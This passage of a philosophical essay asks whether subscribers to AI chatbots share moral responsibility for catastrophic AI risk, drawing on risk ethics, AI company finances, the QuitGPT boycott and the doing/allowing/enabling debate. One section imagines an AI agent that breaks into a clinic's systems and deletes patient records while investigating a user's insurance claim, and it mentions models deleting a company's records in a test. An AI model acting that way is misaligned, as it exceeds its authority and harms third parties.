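Pogge could point to millions of deaths from poverty every year, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. This leaves open whether the developers will have wronged anybody if the next hundred years go well.

Pogge's wording leaves some room to count risk. He says that people must have "secure access to the objects of their human rights", and a person can lack security without having lost anything yet. A family that eats every day does not have secure access to food if their landlord could cut it off whenever he liked. But nobody's access to anything is perfectly secure, so the phrase does not specify how much risk is too much.

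Philosophers' examples suggest that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if they come to no harm. Steinhoff imagines someone who knowingly hires a serial child abuser to work in a kindergarten and pays a detective to watch him. The detective stops all eight of his attempts, so no child is abused, but the person who hired him has still broken a duty not to impose a terrible and unnecessary risk. In *Collective Responsibility for Severe Poverty*, Brooks describes two factories that both exceed a safe limit without hurting anyone downstream. He holds each owner responsible for a wrong, though not for harmful consequences.

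One explanation is that the risk itself is a kind of harm. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that it harms a person's autonomy, which depends on having enough acceptable options. If someone sets traps on the paths around a village, the villagers have fewer safe ways to live, even if nobody steps in one. Oberdiek admits that not every risk has this effect, since a trap in a remote forest removes no options for someone who never leaves the city. But nobody could avoid an AI takeover by changing jobs or moving house, so the danger from advanced AI is not remote in that sense.

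A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell (2013) objected that risk limits options only metaphorically. This seems fair when the person at risk knows nothing about it. Someone who never learns of the traps, and never steps in one, goes everywhere she would have gone anyway. Rowe also challenges Oberdiek in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, but he thinks that a drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian without her noticing plausibly wrongs her. It seems right that she has a complaint even if she has lost nothing, and this is enough for the argument about AI, since negative duties cover wrongful risk too.

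Another approach starts from what people owe when they impose a risk on others. On standard theories, people are liable only if they have caused harm. McCarthy's *Liability and Risk* (1996) rejects that condition and bases liability on the risk they imposed. On his theory, developers might owe something to the people they expose to danger, even if nobody is harmed.

But if every risk wronged someone, nobody could drive to work or light a stove without wronging someone, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two solutions and finds difficulties with both. On the first, a risk violates rights only above some threshold. On the second, good reasons can override the right, perhaps if compensation follows. Compensation is little use after a catastrophe. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses,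 and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to risk harm that no one could realistically repair. This principle would condemn risking human extinction. But no one can repair a single death either, so the principle seems to forbid driving too, unless it allows for very small chances.

The puzzle may come partly from thinking of risk only as probability. Smith (2024), in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*, separates probability from normalcy, which is roughly whether an outcome would need special explanation. When a careful driver hits a child, we expect to find an unusual cause. If a company built a superintelligence without a plan for controlling it and then lost control, the loss would need little explanation. The distinction is promising for AI because we could use it to condemn reckless development without estimating the probability of harm.

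All these proposals count more clearly against developers than against buyers. The risk from a developer's work might exceed any sensible threshold, while one subscription adds far too little to reach it on its own, unless so many lives are at stake that even a tiny addition is serious. A single $20 payment would also cause a catastrophe only through a very unusual chain of events. Even if risk is what makes the developer's conduct wrong, a buyer can still ask how much of that risk she is responsible for.

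### Could buyers do wrong together?

Buyers might be responsible for more if we considered them as a group. Wringe thinks Pogge needs to treat citizens as a group in a similar way, because Pogge's claims are about what "we" are doing, and such claims are ambiguous. They can be true of each member, as when the fans are jubilant, or of the group as a whole, as when a team has outscored its opponents though no single player need have done so. "We are violating the rights of the poor" might be true only of the group, and then it would not follow that any particular citizen is violating them.

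A group can also produce a result without acting together. Walkers who cross a lawn one after another wear a path in the grass, but on most theories this is not a collective action. Wringe argues that Pogge needs an agent made up of many people, not just separate contributions. The philosopher Peter French's work on corporations suggests what such an agent might look like. For French, a corporation acts when its members make decisions through its official procedures. States act in a similar way, and Wringe suggests that states negotiating through international bodies may form a loose collective of collectives, an agent that could violate the rights of the poor.

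Wringe accepts Pogge's claim about what "we" are doing but denies that it shows what individuals should do. A committee can violate somebody's rights even if each member has a good excuse for voting the wrong way, such as misleading evidence. How much of a group's responsibility its members share depends on how the group works. Workers who run a cooperative together would normally bear more of it than employees whose managers tell them nothing.

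In the case of AI, the developer is easy to identify as a collective agent, because it is a corporation with directors and procedures for making decisions. Its customers take no part in those procedures, so they are not members to whom its responsibility might pass down. As a group, they resemble the walkers on the lawn, since each pays for her own reasons and they have no way of making decisions together. To become a collective agent they would have to organise, perhaps in a buyers' association that could set safety conditions for developers and hold its own members to them. Boycott organisers probably come closest to this, but they are not customers.

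Christopher Kutz offers a less demanding theory, on which people act together if each intends to do her part in a common project. It is far from obvious that subscribers have such an intention, and Wringe doubts that it would make them answerable for the results even if they did. In Kutz's example, somebody at a picnic carelessly spreads a rug over a neighbour's flowers, and Kutz holds all the picnickers accountable. Wringe contrasts this with a rock festival where some of the audience dump their rubbish in a farmer's field. A well-behaved fan cannot control the others, and she owes them no explanation if she stays at home. Wringe thinks that she is not accountable for the rubbish, and that taking part in the world economy is more like attending the festival than joining the picnic.

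Paying for a chatbot is also more like attending the festival, since one subscriber cannot control the others and need not explain to them why she cancelled. But in Wringe's story the audience does the damage, whereas with AI the developers do, and they correspond to the festival's organisers. Suppose the organisers have announced that they will spend part of the ticket money on dumping waste in the farmer's field. A fan who buys a ticket is no more responsible for the other fans than she was before. If she does wrong, it is through what she does with her own money, and the farmer could fairly ask whether her ticket helps pay for the dumping.

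## What does a purchase do for an AI developer?

Outsiders got their first detailed look at a frontier developer's accounts in October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. It spent $2.4 billion on the computing needed to answer customers' requests and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models.

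For every $20 of revenue, Anthropic spent about $3 on running its models for customers and about $12 on computing to develop its next ones. These are averages. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee may cost more or less to serve than a business that pays by usage, and Anthropic also had investors' money to spend, so nobody can trace a subscriber's $20 to a particular chip. Still, these accounts give her little reason to think that she is paying only for today's fairly safe models.

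Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, gives a lower figure for all of the company's computing and infrastructure, about $9 billion or 55% of revenue. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but by either one, computing cost more than half of revenue. Zinner adds that a year earlier these costs were about twice Anthropic's revenue, so investors had to cover the difference. Customers now pay enough to cover the whole computing bill.

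OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come mostly from leaks and remarks to investors. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and also one of its investors. By October 2026, OpenAI's revenue had grown to a rate of $50 billion a year, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The earlier figure of $70 billion came from an attempt to copy Anthropic's accounting, which counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys through a cloud company. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

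Businesses bring in most of the money. At Anthropic, enterprise customers who pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of the half-year's revenue, or 80%. OpenAI's finance chief told investors in August that the company now earns more from businesses than from consumers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. OpenAI's consumer business is growing too, and added more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

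The woman's $240 a year would be about $1 of every $200 million in OpenAI's revenue, and the bank's $2.4 million would be about $1 of every $21,000.

### Are developers short of money?

Some people who fear advanced AI still pay for a chatbot because they think developers are not held back by a lack of money. If investors are eager to buy a company's shares, it can raise what it needs whether or not one more subscriber signs up. The subscriber's payments may make the shares slightly more valuable, but that mainly benefits existing shareholders.

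Suppose a developer sells shares to raise $100 billion for data centres. If investors think the company will be worth $1 trillion after the sale, they get 10% of it. If extra subscribers raise that value to $1.25 trillion, they get only 8%. The developer builds the same data centres in both cases, so the extra subscribers only reduce how much of the company its existing owners give up.

Others reply that investors are eager only because they expect customers to pay. If a billion people used chatbots for free but nobody bought a subscription, few investors would put hundreds of billions of dollars into training the next models. On this view, a subscriber gives the developer $20 a month and adds a little to the evidence that frontier AI can make money.

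The figures give the first argument considerable support. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its share sale and still had $131 billion of it. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that investors paid more than the expected price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A company with this much cash will not cancel a training run because one customer leaves.

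But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. It has agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. Herrera and Kahn put its total commitments, including leased chips, at up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of this even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its customers can mostly cut back or leave at short notice, and in June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The company told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." These figures suggest that the statement described a real need and was not only legal caution.

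Developers also use their sales to attract investment. When Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion, it cited growing business adoption and revenue running at more than $47 billion a year, and said it would use part of the new money to expand its computing capacity. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). OpenAI had spent nearly three dollars for every dollar it earned the year before, so its investors must have been paying largely for revenue they expected later.

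By a rough calculation, a $240 subscription might correspond to about $400 of new investment in Anthropic, on top of the $240 itself. Forlini estimates Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.9 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and the company raised $117.6 billion by selling shares in November. That is about $1.70 of new capital for every dollar of yearly revenue.

This average almost certainly overstates what one cancellation would do. Even if investors had known about it and lowered their valuation of the company in proportion, each share would have lost far less than a thousandth of a cent, and Anthropic would surely still have sold its shares at $83. Whether an effect this small or unlikely can make a purchase wrong is a separate moral question.

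So the dilution argument is probably right about a single subscriber while investors are enthusiastic. It fails for buyers as a group, because their continued payments are part of why developers can raise money so easily. It would also be weaker if investors became nervous about data-centre costs. A developer might then have to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, and every large contract would matter more.

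### Conversations and habits

Chats can also be useful as training material. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could both train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out, while their standard business terms excluded customers' data by default. The woman's questions about tax forms might therefore help train a later model, whereas the bank would supply money but not its documents. Users who pay nothing can supply data too, and OpenAI now earns money by showing them ads. By October 2026, 100,000 advertisers had signed up to appear in ChatGPT. One more conversation can't be worth much to a company with a billion users, but developers also learn from how people use their models overall. If businesses pay mostly for help with programming, a developer has good reason to improve the next model's programming.

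Buyers may also make frontier AI seem normal. When an employee drafts reports with a chatbot, her manager comes to expect reports faster, and her colleagues may then feel that they need a chatbot too. A June 2026 survey found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?*, 2026). ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users that month.

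The habit of using AI has spread even though surveys regularly find Americans more worried than excited about it. But people who depend on a product may be reluctant to vote for limits on it. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a marketplace for personal data, expects many opponents of data centres to hesitate if the alternative is losing ChatGPT. He is only guessing, and he has a commercial interest in AI, but his guess seems plausible.

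The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff gives users a much larger role, arguing in the *Conclusion* to his book *The Ethics of AI* that most AI depends on the "collectively shared behaviour and habits" of people who use digital services. He means the whole industry that relies on data people produce online, including chatbots. Each person's behaviour may be sensible or just fun, and the damage becomes visible only when we look at everyone's together.

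Mühlhoff's account leaves out a lot about frontier models, which also depend on scarce chips, skilled engineers and patient investors. But he is right that the industry could not go on for long without its users, and Anthropic's dependence on rapid growth supports this. He thinks ethics has concentrated too much on individual choices, and he looks to political movements and regulation rather than asking people to agonise over their subscriptions.

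### What happened when people quit ChatGPT

Most of the evidence about what happens when customers leave comes from QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026 and urges people to cancel ChatGPT. Its organisers started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated millions of dollars to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the American military's classified networks. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the non-profit Psst.org, the organisers demand that OpenAI's executives stop such donations and that the company refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. They say they are not against AI, so OpenAI could meet all their demands without slowing the training of its next model.

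The campaign's counts are hard to compare:

- Early on, more than 17,000 people had signed pledges that they had cancelled or would cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.
- Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions, while the campaign's website claimed 700,000 people had committed to the boycott.
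- By 2 March the organisers claimed that 1.5 million had taken action. Farrant (2026), in *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal*, explains that this included people who had only shared a message on social media.
- In June Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported a claim of 700,000 pledges to cancel.

The organisers later said that 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that they had directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations, and nobody has verified even that number. If all 200,000 had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, roughly a thousandth of its revenue in October. The organisers also say they reduced its market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times the lost annual subscription revenue, so they seem to have multiplied that revenue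 to get the figure rather than observed a fall in price.

The app-analytics company Sensor Tower has better evidence about the first few days. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. The number of people using it in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Use may dip every weekend, so the fall of only 2% from the previous week is a better guide. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on the Monday. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, so some people who deleted it may have kept paying.

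Many people seem to have moved to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, after the company refused to work with the military on the military's terms. On 2 March, Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue had risen 28% on 27 February and another 25% the next day. These gains were from a low base, since ChatGPT still had 60 times as many mobile users.

OpenAI kept growing during the QuitGPT boycott. By August its annualized revenue was more than $40 billion, about double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). It might have grown a little faster without the boycott, but the campaign did not put it in financial trouble. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman had hoped the boycott would do more. In a post reproduced in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, he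 called OpenAI "genuinely fragile" because it was losing market share and money, and compared the moment to the Montgomery bus boycott. He was right that investors watch subscriber numbers, but OpenAI's March fundraising suggests that those numbers did not alarm them.

The campaign may have had more effect on OpenAI's politics. Its organisers say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted to staff that he had handled the military deal badly. Brockman has also reportedly backed out of donations to Leading the Future, a fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that Brockman and his wife had initially promised $50 million and that he changed course after intense criticism. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups asking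 politicians to refuse the fund's money. Other people were attacking the fund too, so the change can't be attributed to the boycott alone. If the boycott did contribute, the lost donations could matter more for safety than the lost subscriptions, because the donations would have paid for campaigns against regulation.

### Could a boycott slow AI down?

Marcus proposes a wider boycott of generative AI in general. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that they cannot make trustworthy, and he would lift the boycott once they "get their house in order". He had hoped for laws when he testified in the US Senate more than three years ago, but he has since lost faith in the government and describes a boycott as a last resort. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that it is time to make a deal with China. Customers cannot negotiate a treaty, but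 a boycott that hurt American companies might make those companies more willing to support one.

Alice Cecile, a programmer and ecologist, shares much of Marcus's alarm but not his hopes for a boycott. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) argues that AI threatens terrible harm and that people can neither uninvent it nor boycott it out of existence. Cecile thinks refusing to use it might help but will not solve the problem.

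QuitGPT's record supports Cecile. Even with millions of supporters and an easy alternative, the campaign barely reduced the use of one chatbot, and Marcus is asking people to give up the alternative as well. But Marcus wants a pause, which might take far less pressure than abolition. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing is in trouble if its revenue merely grows too slowly. Businesses supply most of that revenue, so they could apply this pressure much more easily than individuals. At the University of Edinburgh, according to QuitGPT's organisers, 500 people have signed a call to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year, which is more than 4,000 subscriptions at $20 a month would bring in.

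The effect of leaving also depends on where the money goes next. If the woman gives up AI, developers as a group lose her $240, although they may recover some of it by cutting prices to attract other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already cutting prices in 2026. If she had been using her flat-fee subscription so heavily that serving her cost more than she paid, the developer would be better off without her. Moving to an equally reckless rival would not improve safety, and could reduce it if her money helps the rival catch up, because companies in a closer race have less time to be careful.

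Switching to a more cautious developer could do some good. It would give that company more money and influence, and show its competitors that customers care about caution. People who left ChatGPT for Claude might reasonably hope for this, since Anthropic's founders say they started the company to help the world avoid AI's dangers. But Mowshowitz finds in the company's prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also takes its central business plan to be using AI to build better AI, which the company says it needs to do to keep up with its rivals. Someone who switched in March may have meant to reward Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, but her subscription also supports the kind of research that worries Hubinger most.

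## Is buying access doing harm, enabling it or allowing it?

A subscriber's money helps a developer train its next models, but the developer's staff decide what to train and how carefully. If those models cause harm, is the subscriber doing harm by paying, or only allowing it? Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, mostly using examples about runaway trolleys, boulders and safety nets. Their tests give conflicting results when applied to a monthly payment.

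### Telling doing from allowing

Fiona Woollard, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, begins her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. The rescuer sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If the rescuer stopped to free him, the other two would die, so the rescuer is permitted to drive on. But if the boulder were blocking the road, it would be wrong to push it onto the trapped man to get through, even though in both cases one man dies and two live.

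Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who began the modern debate in 1967, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. In her view, people do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or remove an obstacle that would have stopped it. Someone who pushes the boulder starts a fatal sequence, while someone who drives past fails to stop one. Woollard finds this account promising but incomplete, because a death that someone allows usually still depends on how they behaved, and Foot never explained in what sense the sequence is independent of them.

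Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. The rescuer who drives past contributes most directly by failing to free the trapped man, because the driving only explains why nobody freed him. Quinn made an exception for machines that act on someone's behalf, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates with a train. You are travelling on it to rescue some drowning people when you see a person tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, even though you never touch the controls.

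Woollard's theory builds on Foot's. It holds that a person does harm when an unbroken chain of facts leads from her conduct to the victim. A merely negative fact about her, such as her not having moved a rock, normally breaks the chain. Woollard makes an exception for protection that belongs to the victim. When Bob drives away in a car that is shielding Victor from a boulder, he allows Victor's death if the car is his own, but does harm if it is Victor's.

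Jeff McMahan, another American philosopher, also thinks it matters who provided the protection. In one of his examples, a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, then moves it to catch two other people. McMahan thinks the firefighter allows the man to die, but an enemy who took the net away would be killing him. On his account, removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and it either isn't working yet or needs their continued help.

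Asking whether the harm would have happened anyway does not settle these complications. Suppose an assassin shoots someone while a second assassin stands ready to fire at the same moment if the first hesitates. The first assassin obviously killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Like Angela's surplus minions, he cannot clear himself by saying that the harm would have happened without him.

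### Enabling as a third category

Pogge has called the leaders of rich countries "hunger's willing executioners", partly because of their tariffs and farm subsidies. Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, reply that such policies do not kill anyone, even if people die as a result of them. A tariff stops poor farmers from selling their crops abroad, and so blocks a way out of poverty. Barry and Øverland argue that a country with such a tariff enables harm, rather than merely allowing people to stay poor. They developed the idea of enabling harm further in their book *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016).

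In a clear case of doing harm, a person's action helps to explain the harm, and an unbroken causal process runs from that action to the victim. In a clear case of allowing harm, neither is true. When someone enables harm, their action helps to explain it, but no unbroken causal process connects the action to the victim.

To show how strict the duty not to enable harm is, Barry and Øverland imagine that a cart is about to crush one of your limbs and that you can stop it only with a large rock. Suppose you could instead use the rock to save a stranger, Sue, from being killed by another cart. They think you may still save your limb. Now suppose the rock is already protecting Sue. They think taking it from her to save your limb is plainly wrong, though perhaps less wrong than saving your limb by dropping the rock on somebody's head.

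Enabling harm also seems easier to justify than doing harm when it would save more lives. If a rock will stop one driver from going over a cliff, it seems permissible to move it to save two people in another car. Most people would not accept killing one person to save two.

In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), a review of the book, Woollard denies that taking Sue's rock is plainly wrong. Matthew Hanser and Samuel Rickless think that enabling harm without malice is no worse than failing to prevent it. Barry answers critics in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019) by asking how the victim would have fared if the other person had not been there. Sue would have been safe if you had never come along, so she has a complaint against you that she would not have against a bystander.

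Enabling harm includes both ducking a bullet that then hits the person behind you, which seems permissible, and selling weapons to a dictator, which does not. Classifying a purchase as enabling harm therefore does not settle how wrong it is.

### What people think about the carts

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested whether people without philosophical training would recognise enabling as a third category. They ran three online experiments with 240 American participants each. Every participant read one version of a short story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, and thirty people read each version. Depending on the version, John pushed the cart, failed to stop it, put down a rock that blocked Tom's escape, or took away a rock that would have protected him. In half the versions, John knew what would happen and could easily have behaved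 differently. In the others, he did not know and could not have been expected to know.

In one experiment, participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In another, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the last experiment, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John did | Did he know? | "Doing", given two options | Doing / allowing / enabling, given three options | Compensation rating |
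|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | Yes | 83% | 80 / 7 / 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushed the cart | No | 57% | 33 / 13 / 53% | 4.87 |
| Failed to stop it | Yes | 10% | 3 / 77 / 20% | 4.27 |
| Failed to stop it | No | 7% | 3 / 80 / 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | Yes | 60% | 33 / 13 / 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | No | 40% | 7 / 17 / 77% | 2.60 |
| Removed the protecting rock | Yes | 63% | 33 / 30 / 37% | 5.87 |
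| Removed the protecting rock | No | 20% | 13 / 23 / 63% | 2.50 |

When participants had only two options, they were divided over the stories in which John moved a rock. When "enabling" was added as a third option, it was the most common choice for these stories, though only one more person chose it than "doing" when John knowingly removed the protecting rock. Controlling for what John knew, the odds that participants chose "enabling" were about four times as high when he blocked Tom's escape as when he pushed the cart. The odds were about twice as high when he removed the rock as when he pushed the cart, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

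The compensation ratings are more useful for thinking about buyers. When John knew what would happen, participants thought he owed Tom nearly as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart. When he did not know, they thought he owed no more for moving a rock than for failing to stop the cart. Knowledge therefore seems to matter a great deal for an enabler. A subscriber who has read the warnings about AI is closer to the John who knew, but she knows only that a catastrophe is possible, whereas he knew that Tom would be hurt.

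These results support only tentative conclusions. More than half of the participants called it enabling when John unknowingly pushed the cart, though he plainly set it rolling. They may have chosen the word partly because it sounded less like an accusation. With 30 people per version, the experiments could also have missed moderate differences between the stories. And none of the stories includes a second person who freely decides to do something harmful, as a developer does after receiving a payment.

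### Four things a user might do

If a person has never paid for AI and declines to join a campaign against a developer, all these philosophers would say that she at most allows harm. Foot accepted that people can sometimes do something by an omission, as when an actor spoils a play by not turning up, but someone who was never in the cast doesn't spoil the play by staying away. A paying customer who ignores a boycott does more than stay out of a campaign, because she keeps paying.

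At the other extreme, an AI model might harm someone while carrying out a user's instructions. Suppose the woman with the chatbot asks an agent to find out why her insurer rejected a claim, and it breaks into a clinic's computers and deletes other patients' records. Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its models deleted a real company's records during a test. On Foot's account, the woman started the sequence that destroyed the records. If the agent is just a tool, Barry and Øverland would also have good reason to say she did harm. If its decisions count as those of another agent, she may only have enabled the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks the answer for people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

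The woman could not have expected a break-in, so she may not be to blame. She might still owe the clinic something, just as participants in the experiment tended to think John owed Tom compensation after innocently pushing the cart. If she discovers that the agent is still deleting records, she should stop it, and she has a stronger reason to do so than a stranger who happens to notice.

The philosopher Jason Hanna gives an example of this stronger duty. Someone has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning, although a bystander should normally save the larger number. But the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. The duty to stop a harm one has started seems stricter than a duty to rescue and less strict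 than a duty not to kill.

Letting a developer train on one's conversations is harder to classify. If the woman never changed the default setting, her failure to opt out sounds like an omission. But she also typed the conversations, and on Quinn's test that action might be her most direct contribution. In one way her data connects her to the next model more closely than her money does, because the developer trains on the conversations themselves but could replace her $20 with anybody's. Since the developer still decides what to build with the data, enabling seems the best description. Her questions about tax forms are unlikely to make a model more dangerous, but an expert who spends months teaching one to find security flaws might contribute more to the danger.

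The accounts disagree most about paying. Quinn's test suggests that paying is doing harm, because the woman's most direct contribution is an action, sending money. She may have done this only once, since her card now pays automatically and each month she merely fails to cancel. But if she leaves the payment running because she wants the chatbot, she is like the passenger in Quinn's example who lets a train keep going because it is taking him where he wants to go. Someone who has forgotten about the subscription has a better claim to be only allowing the payment.

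Quinn's test seems too broad for this purpose. A grocer who sells a murderer his breakfast also contributes by an action, but it would be strange to say that the grocer does harm.

On Foot's account, the woman did not start the sequence, because the developer was training models before she signed up. Developers could not carry on for long without customers, so buyers together may keep the sequence going, but she alone does not. If lack of money is an obstacle that she helps to remove, Foot would seem to classify her payment as allowing harm. That is too lenient, because by the same reasoning someone who gave a murderer the money for a gun would merely be allowing the murder.

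McMahan's test produces an even odder result for a customer who cancels in March and signs up again in June. If her refusal to pay was a barrier to harm, she provided it herself and had to maintain it, so by paying again she would merely be allowing harm. But McMahan designed his test for cases involving nets and respirators, and he might well not apply it to sales.

Woollard criticises Barry and Øverland for explaining unbroken causal processes mainly in terms of physical energy. She points out that an online donation can also be part of an unbroken sequence. A subscriber therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that her payment doesn't physically push anything. This leaves open whether the sequence remains unbroken when the recipient is free to decide how to use the money.

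Barry and Øverland discuss a case much closer to the subscriber's. A country buys oil or minerals from an oppressive regime, which uses the income to maintain security forces that terrorise its people. They say the buyer enables the harm by helping the regime obtain the means for it. Enabling is also the most natural description of paying a developer. The subscriber supplies money that the developer can use to endanger people, but she does not train the models.

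### Does the developer's free choice protect the buyer?

The subscriber's best argument is that the developer makes its own decisions after it receives her $20. Its executives understand the risks better than she does, and they remain free to spend more on safety, pay a dividend or stop training frontier models altogether. Many people think that people are less responsible for a harm when their actions lead to it only through somebody else's free choice. On this view, the developer's decision reduces the subscriber's responsibility, and she may not even be responsible for enabling the harm.

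That conclusion is too quick. Barry and Øverland imagine handing a loaded gun to someone who will probably use it to kill an innocent person. They think this is wrong even if it is the only way to save your own life. By contrast, you may decline to stop the killer from getting a gun if you would die stopping him. The killer chooses freely whether to shoot in both cases, so his free choice cannot make supplying the gun the same as merely failing to intervene. In their view, the duty not to enable harm can become stricter when someone else wrongfully does the harm.

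Barry and Øverland are almost as strict about paying the regime as they are about the gun, even though a gun is a direct means of killing and money can be spent on anything. In their view, you may not buy the regime's resources if you are certain that the money will enable it to kill or terrorise someone who would otherwise be fine, even if refusing means losing a limb.

Both conditions matter, and the subscriber's case meets neither. She cannot be certain that her money will help to cause a catastrophe, and the people in danger would not be safe if she cancelled. Her duty is therefore weaker than the duty not to pay the regime. But she also has much less to lose. If people can be required to give up a limb to avoid a harm that is certain, she might still be required to give up a chatbot when the harm is only possible.

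Her money is an incentive for the developer as well as a resource. Developers take risks partly because they expect people to pay for the results. If her payment gives the developer a reason to train dangerous models, she cannot so easily treat its decision as separate from what she did. A person who hires a killer cannot escape blame by saying that the killer was free to refuse. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* describes ten people who vote on whether to hire a man to break a rival's legs. Eight vote in favour, and Barry holds all eight responsible along with the man they hire, though no single vote was necessary.

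According to McMahan in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, the philosopher Frances Kamm goes further. She thinks that when one person acts on behalf of another, all the responsibility for bad effects can sometimes pass to the second person. An AI company does not train its models on a subscriber's behalf, so its responsibility would not pass to subscribers in this way.

The question is whether buying a product is enough like hiring someone to do the dangerous thing. Two cases help to separate them:

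- **Hiring.** A woman has a tree stump in her garden, which is next to a school playground. She pays a local baker, who is handy with explosives, $20 to blast it out while the children are playing.
- **Buying bread.** A man buys enough bread from the same baker to give him a profit of $20. He knows that the baker will spend it on blasting a stump out of his own garden, which is also next to the playground.

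Even if the danger to the children is the same in both cases and the baker always has a free choice, the woman who hires him seems much more responsible for the danger than the man does. We can fairly say that she is putting the children at risk, whereas the man is at most helping the baker to do so.

Perhaps this is only because the woman makes a difference and the man does not. To test this, suppose the baker was $20 short and could not have bought the explosives without the man's money. The man's purchase now looks much worse, but still not as bad as hiring the baker to set off the blast.

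The remaining difference is what they pay for. The baker has to blast the stump to earn the woman's money. The man gets the same bread, and the baker the same profit, whether or not there is an explosion. The baker's free choice therefore separates the man from the blast more than it separates the woman, because the sale of bread gives the baker no reason to make that choice.

Buying access from an AI developer falls between these cases. Suppose the baker is blasting out the stump to make room for a bigger oven, which he wants because he expects his customers to keep buying bread. The man now gives the baker part of his reason for blasting, as well as money. He never asked for the oven, but the baker is building it partly for him. This seems worse than paying for the baker's private gardening but not as bad as hiring him.

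A subscriber did not ask the developer to take risks with its next model, and the model she uses already exists. But developers train new models expecting people like her to pay for them. The trade in stolen bicycles is similar. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle after the theft did not steal it, and English law treats handling stolen goods as a different offence from theft. But thieves steal more bicycles because they expect to find buyers.

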